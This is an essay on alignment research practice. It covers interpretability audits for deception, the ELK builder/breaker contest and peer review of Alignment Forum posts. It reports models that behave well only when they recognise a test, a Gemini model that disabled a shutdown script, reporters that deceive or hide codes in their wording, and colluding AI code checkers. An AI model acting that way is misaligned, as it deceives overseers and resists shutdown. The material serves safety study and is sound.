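In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023), a moderator asked Segerie for his strongest argument. He began with auditing for deception, a theory of impact his post had attacked at nearly every step.

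Segerie started with Nanda's remark that looking at "random bits of the model" might be enough. Researchers had worked out how GPT-2, a small language model, chooses the right name to complete a sentence, and he couldn't see how that would help anyone find deception. Ngo called this a straw man. Nanda did write those words, but Segerie himself said in the debate that the argument needed strengthening before he attacked it.

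His other objections were more serious. Auditors may not be able to interpret what they find. A part of the network that responds to pictures of guns, for example, may show only that the model can recognise guns. A deceptive model that has never had a chance to seize power may also have no plan for auditors to find. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Segerie put the field at level 2 of Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer some means of combating deception.

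He also expected less demanding methods to work. He thought the first human-level systems would have to write out much of their reasoning, where people could read it. He put the probability of a set of hypotheses along these lines at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed them, put it at 20%.

The last steps of the chain are vulnerable to a dilemma that Segerie took from Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind. If an audit finds that a model is safe, skipping the audit would have done no harm. If it finds that the model is deadly, the developer holds it back and somebody else releases a deadly one. Shah had raised this in a comment on Nanda's list, and one reader thought he was calling audits useless before rereading and seeing that he had only said he was more excited about using interpretability during training. The dilemma leaves out that the developer could repair the model,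 although that requires understanding what went wrong.

In one of the best replies, Hubinger agreed that detecting deception with interpretability was very hard, but he thought the alternatives were even harder. He doubted that reading a model's reasoning would work, because a deceptive model doesn't have to write its deception down legibly.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguished between two approaches that Segerie had mostly treated together. He argued that trying to understand a model from its smallest parts up is useful only if it achieves very ambitious goals, and estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages. He saw a clearer path for methods that look for something specific at a higher level and leave most of the model unexplained.

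### What happened to auditing

Many researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would make a detailed understanding of models possible. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, ideally features with meanings people can recognise. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on the technique. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few such features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The technique also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

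Segerie had argued that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. The DeepMind result doesn't confirm this, because it compared the features with probes, simple classifiers that also read the model's internal activity. It is evidence against one elaborate tool, but hardly against Nanda's theory, which doesn't depend on how auditors read the activity. Opinions of the tool still differ. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls it valuable, and Segerie, reviewing his own post, gave the tool as the main reason he had become more hopeful about interpretability.

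The theory got its best support from a safety audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Auditors who looked only at the test results would have been falsely reassured. But changing a model's internal activity can itself cause bad behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

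In 2025, another commenter on Segerie's post cited a similar case from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on its tasks scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but a feature associated with toxic personas was more active in it than in the original model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents that used the method also outperformed baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Because the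 training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, the team checked its findings with other methods.

Segerie's advice to try something simpler has also worked in practice. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team never had to look inside it.

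It is less clear how long reading the reasoning will be enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both results support Hubinger's reply more than Segerie's 60%, although Segerie also urged developers to train models in ways that keep their reasoning readable.

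Segerie and Greenblatt were largely right about how hard it is to understand everything in a model. Nanda and colleagues now consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, and Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where his team used to aim mainly at fully understanding models. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating incidents and monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words.

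Nobody has yet tested Hubinger's point about the cleaning robot. He worries about a model that has no plan for an audit to find, whereas the audits of Claude found something the model was representing at the time, that it was in a test. It is also unclear whether detection works on a model that is good at hiding. Nanda argued in 2022 that a model can't learn to disguise its thoughts because it gets no feedback on how they are represented, but that argument fails if developers train against the detector. Shah's dilemma did not arise in the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, since neither found anything that forced Anthropic to choose between safety and falling behind a rival. Anthropic released both models.

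### What happened to prediction

The evidence on prediction favours Segerie more clearly. The field's successes, as listed by Nanda and colleagues, include discovering unexpected phenomena inside models and helping to explain worrying behaviour. These are findings about models that already existed, and none is a forecast of what a larger model would do.

The team has also become more doubtful that findings carry over from small models to large ones. It no longer treats tiny language models as a good default for research, because it is too easy to spend months on quirks that won't generalise. Nanda and colleagues hope their methods will carry over, which is a much more modest hope than finding a law of how abilities emerge. For example, they think seeing what suppresses test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is one of the best ways to predict what will suppress it in later models.

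Lindsey wants interpretability to help his team anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. That is closer to Nanda's original hope, but so far it is only an aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, still listed applying the field's methods to specific goals as an open problem. Researchers might yet predict future systems with better tools, but nobody set a deadline, so that version of the theory could remain untested indefinitely.

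### What a critic can do with the steps

People who say that understanding AI must help are hard to argue with until they explain how. Once they write down the steps, a critic can deny one without disputing the others. Segerie denied that auditors needed to look inside models, and Hubinger could answer him on exactly that point. Written steps also make later results easier to interpret. Without them, readers could easily mistake the failure of sparse autoencoders for a failure of auditing in general. MATS awards points for stated assumptions, which similarly lets critics of fellows' plans challenge a single assumption.

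Ngo complained that much of Segerie's post took the form "I don't see how X", when nobody sees how to do something before someone invents the technique. Segerie's claim that the field was nowhere near detecting deception had this weakness, and it looked much too strong within three years. Segerie's claim that methods that take less effort would do the same job was more useful, because researchers could test it case by case. It held for Gemini's shutdown script but failed for Sonnet 4.5.

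Ngo also complained that Segerie hadn't made a positive case for his alternatives. Segerie had asserted that two makers of educational videos had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. He may be right, but he would need to lay out the steps from someone watching a video to a safer decision about AI. When a learner's critique ends with "they should have worked on something else", a mentor can ask for the steps by which that other work would reduce risk.

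### Chains written after the choice

People often choose their work for other reasons and write the theory of impact afterwards. Segerie admits that he was looking for a way to use his background in maths and machine learning, and went into interpretability without asking many questions. He also noted that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 or so final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training course, were on interpretability. An organiser of the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that the students had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers. That is a reasonable defence of the course, but it also suggests that those researchers influenced the students' choices more than any theory of impact did.

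Nanda was already an interpretability researcher when he compiled his list, and he collected only arguments in favour. The workshop exercise in *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) builds on the list and was for researchers, many of whom were also already excited about the area.

Even for the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the reasoning from theory of change to task was tidied up later. Nanda and colleagues use the problem of test awareness as a worked example of a project that starts with a theory of change, derives a goal from it, and then finds a task to measure progress. But further on, they report that the work at Anthropic began when someone wondered what would happen if the model were steered towards thinking it was in real use.

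Commenting on the DeepMind team's new direction, Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. He worries that asking people for a theory of change steers them away from work that could lead to such breakthroughs. Another commenter replied that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger.

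Nanda and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period but must then find an objective test of what they have learned. Their own team aims for a period of about two weeks. Researchers who can't find a test should usually move on. The team lets people choose the test after they have the insight, which leaves room for rationalisation, because someone with twenty possible tests can probably find one that their work passes. As a safeguard, researchers should ask whether passing the test would really make them believe they were closer to their goal.

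A chain written afterwards can still be sound, since the writer's motive doesn't affect whether each step holds. The danger is that the writer may leave out a doubtful step or a better project. Changing course when a step fails is one sign that the chain is more than a rationalisation. The DeepMind team did this with sparse autoencoders and said so publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a longstanding critic of the field, thanked Nanda for it because "most people pivot quietly", although he also thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

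The team changed course only partly. It asked how interpretability researchers could have the most impact, which is a narrower question than which work would reduce the risk most. That is sensible for people who have spent years acquiring rare skills. A new fellow has invested less in such skills, and could write out a theory of impact for each of two or three rival projects before choosing one, including a result that would make them drop the project.

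## Proposals answered by counterexamples in the ELK prize

Ngo's complaint about Segerie was that "I don't see how this could work" is a weak argument. Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center, holds critics to a higher standard, requiring them to describe a specific situation in which the idea fails. In 2022 the centre invited outsiders to propose solutions to the ELK problem under this standard, and published the counterexamples that defeated their proposals.

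### Builder and breaker

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible way to train an AI and thinking of a plausible story in which the trained AI deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he changes or replaces the training method. Otherwise, he fills in more detail about the method, which makes failures easier to find. He would consider the work a success if he ended up with a precise method that he can't break, or with a general explanation of why every method breaks.

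The failure stories need checking too. In one of his, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. The problem came back when he changed the story so that the AI used a less detailed model that was still alien to people.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the method as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a case in which it might fail. The builder then says what the AI should learn in that case, and the breaker describes something bad it could learn instead. The builder can argue that the case makes no sense. If that argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

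### The diamond and the camera

They used the game on a problem in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so the AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose actions whose videos look good to them. But a video of a safe diamond looks the same as a video of a convincing fake, or of a picture placed in front of the camera. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a way to fool those too.

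But the predictor, the part of the AI that makes the predictions, must be using the information that the diamond is gone. Otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show after such an elaborate trick. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report information like this. Christiano and colleagues add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

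To win a round, the breaker has to show that the AI understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. This avoids borderline cases and arguments about what knowledge is.

### Four rounds of the game

The obvious proposal is to train the reporter on cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. In the breaker's counterexample, the reporter predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the human simulator. Because people are right about the easy cases, it gives the same answers in training as an honest reporter would, and nothing guarantees that training will produce the honest one. If a trick fools people, the human simulator will say that the diamond is safe even if it isn't.

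The builder looks for training cases that would separate the honest reporter from the human simulator. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the video, since the operator knows what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong. The breaker therefore imagines a more thorough human simulator, which checks for all 100 flaws. It does as well as the honest reporter in training, but it still misses a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

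The next proposal is to have AI assistants teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, which would be hard to achieve. The breaker objects that the teaching may require too much computing power. Training an AI to predict how proteins fold might take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the same is true of the vault, the predictor will learn things that nobody can teach people within the computing budget, and the reporter can simulate well-taught people who still get fooled. The problem includes a budget because the centre wants a method that costs only slightly more than training the unsafe AI.

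Since better data hasn't worked, the builder tries penalising the way a dishonest reporter computes its answers. If a robber takes the diamond, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator needs the rest of the predicted video, because people might notice a later clue, such as a tear in a fake screen. So the builder penalises reporters that depend on the late stages of the prediction. The breaker then imagines a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can tell either what is true or what people will believe therefore finishes before the honest one and gives the wrong answer.

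Someone who follows these rounds learns why each idea failed and what the next one has to fix. Olah's rating exercise teaches these things only if the mentor also discusses the score.

### The contest

Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem, as long as it survived every counterexample already published. The most promising ideas could earn up to $50,000. If the centre posted a counterexample to an entry during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

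The centre had already answered some outsiders' ideas in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which traced them to two hopes. One was that other sensors or experiments would reveal the tampering. The breaker answers that the AI may have replaced everything people can observe with a convincing simulation. The other hope was that hidden tampering would resemble the clumsy kind that people can recognise, but the two may share nothing that a person could see.

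The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. By the end of the contest, the centre had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the full $50,000.

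This was a large response compared with the earlier AI Alignment Prize, which drew 99 entries over four rounds and only 10 in the last, according to the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The ELK contest gave people a single problem and several worked examples to imitate, which probably helped, but it also offered much more money.

The centre sorted about 90% of the submissions into families. These are some of the main ones:

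| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Two worlds can produce the same video, and only an honest reporter tells them apart | The reporter uses the internal state like dice, to pick any story that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The truth should be more useful than a human's mistaken beliefs | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in answers that people can't check |
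| Require similar answers about similar worlds | The human simulator changes its answer abruptly when a trick becomes just too fast to see | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | An honest reporter doesn't need the predicted video | Working out what people will believe sometimes takes less information than working out the truth |
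| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Keeping a reporter honest may need only small updates | The predictor starts using a completely new way to predict, and imitating people is the easier update |

In several of these counterexamples, the breaker assumes, as the centre allowed, that simulating a person is far simpler than translating the predictor's internal state into human terms. Suppose the honest reporter needs 1,000 units of computation and the human simulator needs 10. If a test makes the simulator do 50 units of extra work, it still needs only 60, so training that favours reporters that use less computation will still favour the dishonest one. If the honest reporter needed only 40 units, the same test would make training favour it instead. Nobody knows the real ratio for a powerful AI. The contest therefore showed that many different ideas depend on this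 one unknown ratio, which is more useful to know than that each idea can fail.

It also means combining these proposals may add little safety. If ten methods all fail when translation takes too much computation, using all ten doesn't help in that case.

The centre's counterexamples were specific, but its judging was not entirely consistent. Some proposals that limited what the reporter could read required a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as an old one, and the centre wasn't sure whether these proposals deserved a prize. It admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of an idea's value. An entrant could therefore learn more from the counterexample than from the size of the prize.

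### What the organisers and entrants got out of it

The centre wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it was willing to pay for ideas it had already considered. It encouraged "dumb questions" and offered to tell anyone who sent a rough outline whether the idea was on track. That feedback was much better timed than at MATS in 2024, where most fellows could expect feedback on their research plan only after doing most of the work.

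The number, quality and similarity of the entries surprised the organisers. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the centre, but most explored approaches it had already thought of. This overlap suggests that newcomers can reach the same ideas as full-time researchers within weeks, at least when someone has laid out the problem for them. It is weaker evidence that the contest found original thinkers, because everyone started from the same long report and list of failures.

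The contest was also a way to find people to hire. A staff member at the centre suggested that a newcomer to alignment with a technical degree would be a fairly good fit for the field if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours, including 10 hours of reading. The staff member stressed that failing to do so was not evidence of a bad fit.

Holden Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education, spent roughly 20 to 30 hours on the contest. His proposals would have earned $15,000 if he hadn't been on the centre's board. He didn't think his ideas were real progress on alignment, but he felt he had achieved his goal of understanding the report well enough to nitpick it. He had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with Christiano, so other beginners would probably learn more slowly. Another entrant, new to the field, said that most of the value came from watching the builder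 and breaker at work, but partly sympathized with the worry that having so many junior researchers work on one problem had reduced independent thinking.

These accounts come from people interested enough to write about the experience, and nobody compared entrants with similar people who spent the time on something else. Entrants had to choose an approach and judge whether it would survive counterexamples, but they didn't practise the part of research taste that involves choosing a question, because the centre had already chosen it.

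### Building and breaking plans together at MATS

At MATS, participants played a cooperative version of this game, in which each group both proposed plans and looked for ways to break them. John Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022) describes workshops he ran for fellows that summer. In one, "Game Tree of Alignment", a group lists strategies for making AI safe, ways each could fail, patches for those failures, and ways the patches could fail. When the tree gets too big to manage, the group looks for problems that recur across branches.

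For example, a group might first propose using one AI to check another's code. This fails if the two cooperate, so someone suggests using a weaker model that is less likely to scheme, but that model misses subtle sabotage. People checking the code themselves would have the same problem. The group has learned that both plans need a checker capable enough to catch subtle sabotage, and it can work on that instead of adding more patches.

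A group of beginners doesn't have an experienced breaker, so it may accept a bad objection or miss a fatal one. A second exercise of Wentworth's could help. Participants take a claim, often one from the tree, and ask what evidence for or against it already exists. In the example, they could look at how often human reviewers catch bugs written by better programmers.

Wentworth reported that participants found the workshops very valuable after doing each one once, but he said he had no idea how often people should repeat them or whether the skills last.

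### Should one conceivable failure be enough?

Christiano has two main reasons for using such a strict standard. First, he fears that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. This is hard to test for in advance because today's models may be too weak to show the problem. Second, Christiano and colleagues argue that the standard makes research faster, because they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

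He still thinks experiments are needed. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy he couldn't break at 25–50%, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter. He wanted people to do theoretical and practical work at the same time, and expected the practical work to end up far larger even if the theory succeeded.

Rohin Shah liked the general method but asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Shah pointed out that people had known for years about a serious difficulty with one of Christiano's own ideas, iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people supervise more capable AIs. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. But he said that he could probably always have told a story about how iterated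 amplification might fail. He had kept working on it anyway, which seems reasonable, because a counterexample can help a researcher see what to repair without being a reason to give up.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a stronger objection in a comment on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He thought the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they explore only a tiny, contorted set of solutions. Turner gave the example of rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and a builder may then invent an extremely complicated scheme to prevent this. Turner would rather find out which training conditions produce which result, and he believed that experiments could already reduce much of the uncertainty.

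Demski replied that a builder can make this argument. In his version of the game, the two players cooperate, and the builder can aim to show that a plan will *probably* work. The breaker then has to find failures that are likely enough to matter. He suggested that Turner might be objecting to a habit of treating counterexamples as decisive, and he didn't see why the game would cause that habit.

Demski's version avoids most of the problem, but the ELK contest used stricter rules. Entrants could dismiss a listed difficulty by arguing that it was impossible or inconsistent with the others, but not that it was unlikely. People who practise under those rules could easily conclude that an idea with a counterexample is bad. Demski describes a related mistake, in which readers see researchers warn that an AI *could* tamper with its own reward and conclude that the researchers are confident it *will*.

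A proposal that fails in the worst case can still be useful later, so a researcher who drops it for that reason may miss a use for it. In the 2022 ELK prize, the family of proposals with the most prizewinners rewarded a reporter for helping another AI. In its most common form, the second AI had to guess the predictor's internal activity from the reporter's answers. This idea failed in the worst case, but the natural language autoencoders that later helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 have a similar structure, in which one copy of the model describes internal activity and a second copy has to reconstruct it from the description.

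The 2022 counterexample is still a good reason to be careful with the tool. A model could hide information in the phrasing of its descriptions, and the reconstruction would be accurate even if the descriptions were misleading. Researchers could test for this by rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning and seeing whether the reconstruction gets much worse. If it does, the wording was carrying information that a human reader would miss.

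### ELK in 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards solving ELK or understanding why it was hard. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible and a 25% chance of major progress within the year. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have found a strategy that works in the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a harder version of the problem, in which a predictor forecasts the camera's picture correctly but in some sense doesn't know whether the scene is real or the result of tampering. Such an AI couldn't give an honest answer even if it wanted to. This undermines the original hope, because a reporter can only report information that the predictor has. The centre called the situation extremely weird and noted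 that one could reasonably say it isn't a failure of ELK.

The Alignment Research Center's current work approaches safety differently. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Running the model many times isn't enough, because a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a catastrophe that happens on one input in a billion. The centre is therefore looking for ways to calculate such quantities from the network's internal structure, and it has an algorithm for simple networks that often does far better than random testing.

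This work gives researchers a kind of feedback that the ELK contest lacked. They can measure an estimate's error against the correct answer on a small network, so they can tell which of two proposals is better instead of only whether each has been broken yet. But the centre's main conjecture is about averages over random networks, and a method that works well on random networks could still fail on a trained model.

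Others have studied ELK in experiments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project on the problem at EleutherAI, an AI research organisation. It begins by noting that researchers who want to know what information a model contains mostly just ask it. This is close to the first proposal in the vault game, and it may work well in ordinary cases. The counterexample concerns cases where people can't check the answer, so experimenters have to create situations in which they know the truth but the people who label the training data don't.

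## Reviews of published alignment research

Entrants to the ELK contest knew that experts would look for flaws in their proposals. People who publish on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss their work, can't count on that. Some posts attract long arguments, while others get no response. Several groups have tried to review this work as journals do in older fields.

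### Three volunteers on the Alignment Forum

*Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021) describes an unofficial project by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret to learn what peer review for AI alignment would look like. They planned to review a range of posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually write guidelines that the forum could adopt.

Shimi (2021) asked for nominations in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* because the three reviewers expected to favour subjects they already knew. Any research output on the Alignment Forum was eligible. Authors could nominate their own work, and readers could nominate a post because they were unsure what to think of it.

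John Wentworth, who ran the MATS workshops a year later, invited people to try to refute five of his own posts. He thought authors should be able to request this kind of criticism when they are confident in a result, but he didn't want it to be the default, because much of the work on the forum is exploratory. Another author had co-written a post to explain why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, but readers then asked him why he thought it was useful. He wanted a reviewer to tell him what had gone wrong.

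Shimi doubted that a research agenda could be reviewed the same way as a finished result. Collman wanted to include agendas, since early criticism of their assumptions could save a lot of work, but he worried that reviewers might push researchers towards directions that are easy to justify.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested two of his posts for review. He first thought the one with a crisp logical argument would suit a technical review better. But he wanted feedback more on the other, a fuzzier post about when transformative AI might arrive, because it mattered more for people's decisions. The three reviewers chose the fuzzier post.

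### A review that turned on one word

In his post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo imagines that AI developers have a trillion times more computing power than they had in 2020, and describes what they could build with it using the ideas of the time. His examples include an enormous game-playing system and a simulation of evolution. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and twelve of them make a trillion.

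The figure comes from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report. She estimated how much extra computing power people would need to train transformative AI using only the knowledge of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median was +12 OOMs, so she gave a 50% chance that a trillion times more computing power would be enough. Kokotajlo thought the chance was much higher. He calculated that raising it to 80%, while otherwise keeping the shape of her estimate, would give a median date for transformative AI in the late 2030s.

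In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Shimi, Collman and Perret (2021) first summarised the post to check that they had understood it. They then assessed how well it succeeded on its own terms, how relevant it was to the field, and what follow-up work would help. Finally, they tried to place it in a scheme of Shimi's that divides alignment research into three areas: which AIs people are likely to build, what good behaviour would mean for them, and how to achieve it. Shimi put the post in the first area, but the other two reviewers weren't convinced it fitted there.

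The three reviewers thought the post succeeded on its own terms. They all found the scenarios worrying and broadly agreed that readers should put more probability on +12 OOMs or less. But they complained that the scenarios lacked detail and that Kokotajlo had left essential information in his references.

Their main criticism was that the argument was relevant only if developers could soon get a trillion times more computing power, and they found no defence of this in the post. They pointed out that bandwidth, the speed at which data moves around a computer, grows much more slowly than computing power. They wrote that if such an increase was out of reach, the post might even persuade some readers that transformative AI was further away.

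Kokotajlo replied that he had never assumed this and didn't believe it. He reasoned that if a trillion times more compute would very probably be enough, then a million times more, which developers might reach much sooner, was also likelier to be enough than people thought. Shimi reread the post and found his mistake. Kokotajlo had asked readers to put most of their probability *by* 10^35 operations, and Shimi had read this as *at* 10^35.

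The summary at the start of the review didn't prevent the error. It included the words "or before", so the three reviewers had described Kokotajlo's conclusion more or less correctly and then criticised a different argument. They also admitted that they had only skimmed Cotra's report, which the post relied on heavily. A better safeguard would have been to ask Kokotajlo, before publishing, whether his argument needed the assumption they were about to attack.

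### The argument after the correction

Shimi still objected, asking why a demonstration that something can be built for a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be built for a million. Kokotajlo replied that someone who has no idea how much steel a local bridge will need, and then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, should drop their highest estimates and become more confident in all the lower ones, including the very low ones.

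Another participant replied that this depends on where the low estimates came from, and illustrated it with a game. You toss two coins and score 1 if the first lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, you can rule out a 3, but you learn nothing about the first coin, so the chance of a 1 is still 50%. Scaling up the remaining chances in proportion would wrongly give 67%.

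The table applies both views to an invented reader who starts with Cotra's 50% and then accepts Kokotajlo's 80%.

| Extra computing power needed | Before | After, in proportion | After, if the evidence doesn't bear on low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to +6 OOMs | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| +7 to +12 OOMs | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| More than +12 OOMs | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Only the first row affects whether the reader should expect transformative AI soon. Kokotajlo thought the last column was overconfident, because it puts about 10% on each order of magnitude just below +12 and then drops sharply. Shimi found a drop there reasonable because, if a trillion times more computing power wasn't enough, something fundamental would probably be missing, and another factor of ten would hardly help.

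Kokotajlo eventually conceded that readers know something about how his evidence bears on the low estimates, so they can't scale everything up by default. The other participant thought the right answer lay between the two columns but wasn't sure where. This disagreement was much more useful than the one in the original review. The three reached it only because an author corrected them in public. A reviewer who sends an anonymous report to a journal may never learn of a similar mistake.

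### How the series ended

Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, of a research agenda by Abram Demski. Demski wanted AI to learn norms roughly as people learn a language, without any source of feedback that is always right. The reviewers objected that language has no single correct usage, since journalists and novelists follow different rules. They also thought a technical part at the end belonged in a separate post. None of the methods in the agenda satisfied them, but they didn't hold this against Demski, as a breaker in the ELK game might have, because an agenda is supposed to describe open problems.

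The series appears to have stopped there. The three seem to have published neither the guidelines nor an account of what they learned or why they stopped. The work may have taken too much time for three volunteers, but this is a guess.

Shimi returned to one of Wentworth's points in an essay he wrote at Conjecture, an AI safety company. He distinguished between research that fits a clear structure from the start and research that grows through repeated rewriting. He agreed with Wentworth that the second kind is rarely ready for all-out criticism, but thought the first kind had the opposite problem, because it polarises readers and often doesn't get productive criticism. Reviewers who use the same format for both could easily be too harsh on the second kind and learn little from reviewing the first.

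One commenter on the project warned that a prominent public review could discourage people from posting unfinished ideas, and wanted reviewers to ask permission first. Shimi thought that researchers who publish in an open forum should welcome a thoughtful review, but agreed that reviewers should at least notify authors. The reviews so far had more or less been done with permission, because he and his colleagues had asked people what they wanted reviewed.

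### Would reviewers look at the details?

In early 2023, one of the people who run LessWrong, a discussion site closely linked to the Alignment Forum, asked users to review alignment posts from 2021. He hoped to learn what a proper review process for the field should look like. He said many people had told him they wanted one, and named Rohin Shah as someone he had discussed it with.

Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He had complained that a lot of alignment work was confused or asserted points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they were better judges than the authors, and he didn't expect them to be. He predicted that they would repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, though he usually found comments on the details more useful. He also thought that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge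 the details of a technical paper. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research took much the same view.

Someone suggested dividing each review into two parts, one about the importance of the work and one about its details. Shah thought academic reviewers already put most of their effort into the details. They usually need only a sentence or two on importance, because their field agrees on which problems matter. Alignment researchers don't agree on this, so a dispute about importance can easily take up the whole review.

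The best reply to Shah was that a reviewer doesn't have to be better than the author, as long as the two miss different errors. Suppose an author finds 40 of the 50 errors in a draft, and a reviewer working alone would find only 25. If they tend to miss different errors, the reviewer should still catch about five of the remaining ten. If they tend to miss the same ones, the reviewer might catch one. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case but didn't change his prediction.

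His doubt is still reasonable, because reviewers also raise mistaken objections. If this reviewer makes 20 of those along with the five good ones, the author has to work through 25 comments to find the good ones. That may be worth the effort for an important paper. The review can also be good practice for the reviewer, but only if the author explains why the 20 were mistaken.

One of LessWrong's organisers thought Shah and Shlegeris were being self-defeating. The organiser argued that they presumably believed they could see errors the authors had missed, so they could write adequate reviews themselves, and that the obstacle was having better things to do. Shah partly agreed. He had written several detailed public reviews in the previous six months, and he gave private comments on papers he found more promising. He estimated that making those comments public might take ten times as much work,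 because he would have to explain himself to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He also guessed that his public reviews were of little use to anyone but the authors.

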